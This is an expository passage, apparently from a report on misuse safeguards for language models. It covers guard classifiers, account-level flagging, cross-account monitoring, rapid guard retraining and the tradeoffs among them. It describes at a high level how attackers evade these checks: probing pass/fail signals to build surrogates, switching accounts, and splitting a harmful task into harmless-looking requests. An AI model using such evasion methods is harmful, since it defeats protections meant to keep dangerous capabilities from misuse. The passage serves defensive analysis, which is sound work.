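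Hiding the guard's score helps less, because it mainly forces the attacker to send more messages. Biggio and Roli list several ways to withhold information, such as keeping the training data secret or adding randomness to the output, but they consider it an open question how well randomness stops an attacker from building a good surrogate. Lowd and Meek's attacks required only the information of whether each message had passed, which a chat user can also see. A reply that stops halfway may reveal even more, because it shows roughly which words raised the score.

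Those extra messages are useful if the provider counts flags per account. Suppose the 10 million daily messages come from 200,000 accounts that send 50 each, and two of these accounts send all 100 attacks. If the provider investigates any account with at least three flags, it will almost certainly find both attackers. If false alarms are independent, only about four innocent users will reach three flags. A third of the investigated accounts would belong to real attackers, compared with about 1% of the individual flags.

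False alarms aren't independent, though. Sharma and colleagues found that their guard increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher could be flagged three times in an afternoon. Attackers can also spread their work across accounts or split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges that switching accounts could defeat its own account-level defence. It also cites an espionage campaign that split its task into such requests to Anthropic's models. Anthropic disrupted the campaign partly by banning the accounts.

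A provider can also look for patterns across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that compares each new request with related activity by other users. In simulated traffic, it identified misuse up to 31% faster than well-tuned monitors that check one conversation at a time.

The remaining advantage is speed, because retraining a small guard takes much less compute than retraining the chat model. *Rapid Response* (2024) found that fine-tuning a guard on a few examples of a new jailbreak greatly reduced that attack's success, with a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this continuously at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Once staff confirm a new threat, language models generate about 4,000 training examples, half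 of them harmless. When the threat is a new kind of disguise, the examples include harmless requests in the same disguise, so that the guard doesn't learn to block the disguise itself. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without human help.

These patches mostly stop attacks that somebody has already noticed. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, July 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked over 99% of attempts to use a jailbreak that had led to US export controls. Like Lowd and Meek's retraining result, that figure covers a known attack and doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one. Even in malware detection, where retraining is routine, the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that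 retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

Improving a guard's detection of one attack can weaken its detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of MTK's harmful reference prompts with examples of a suffix attack it was missing. On Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change made MTK worse at detecting the suffix attack and cut average detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

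A day's delay matters little for spam, where the worst result is some unwanted email, but much more if a jailbreak gives away instructions for a weapon, because no later patch can take them back. For the most dangerous abilities, a provider may have to get the guard right before release. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).
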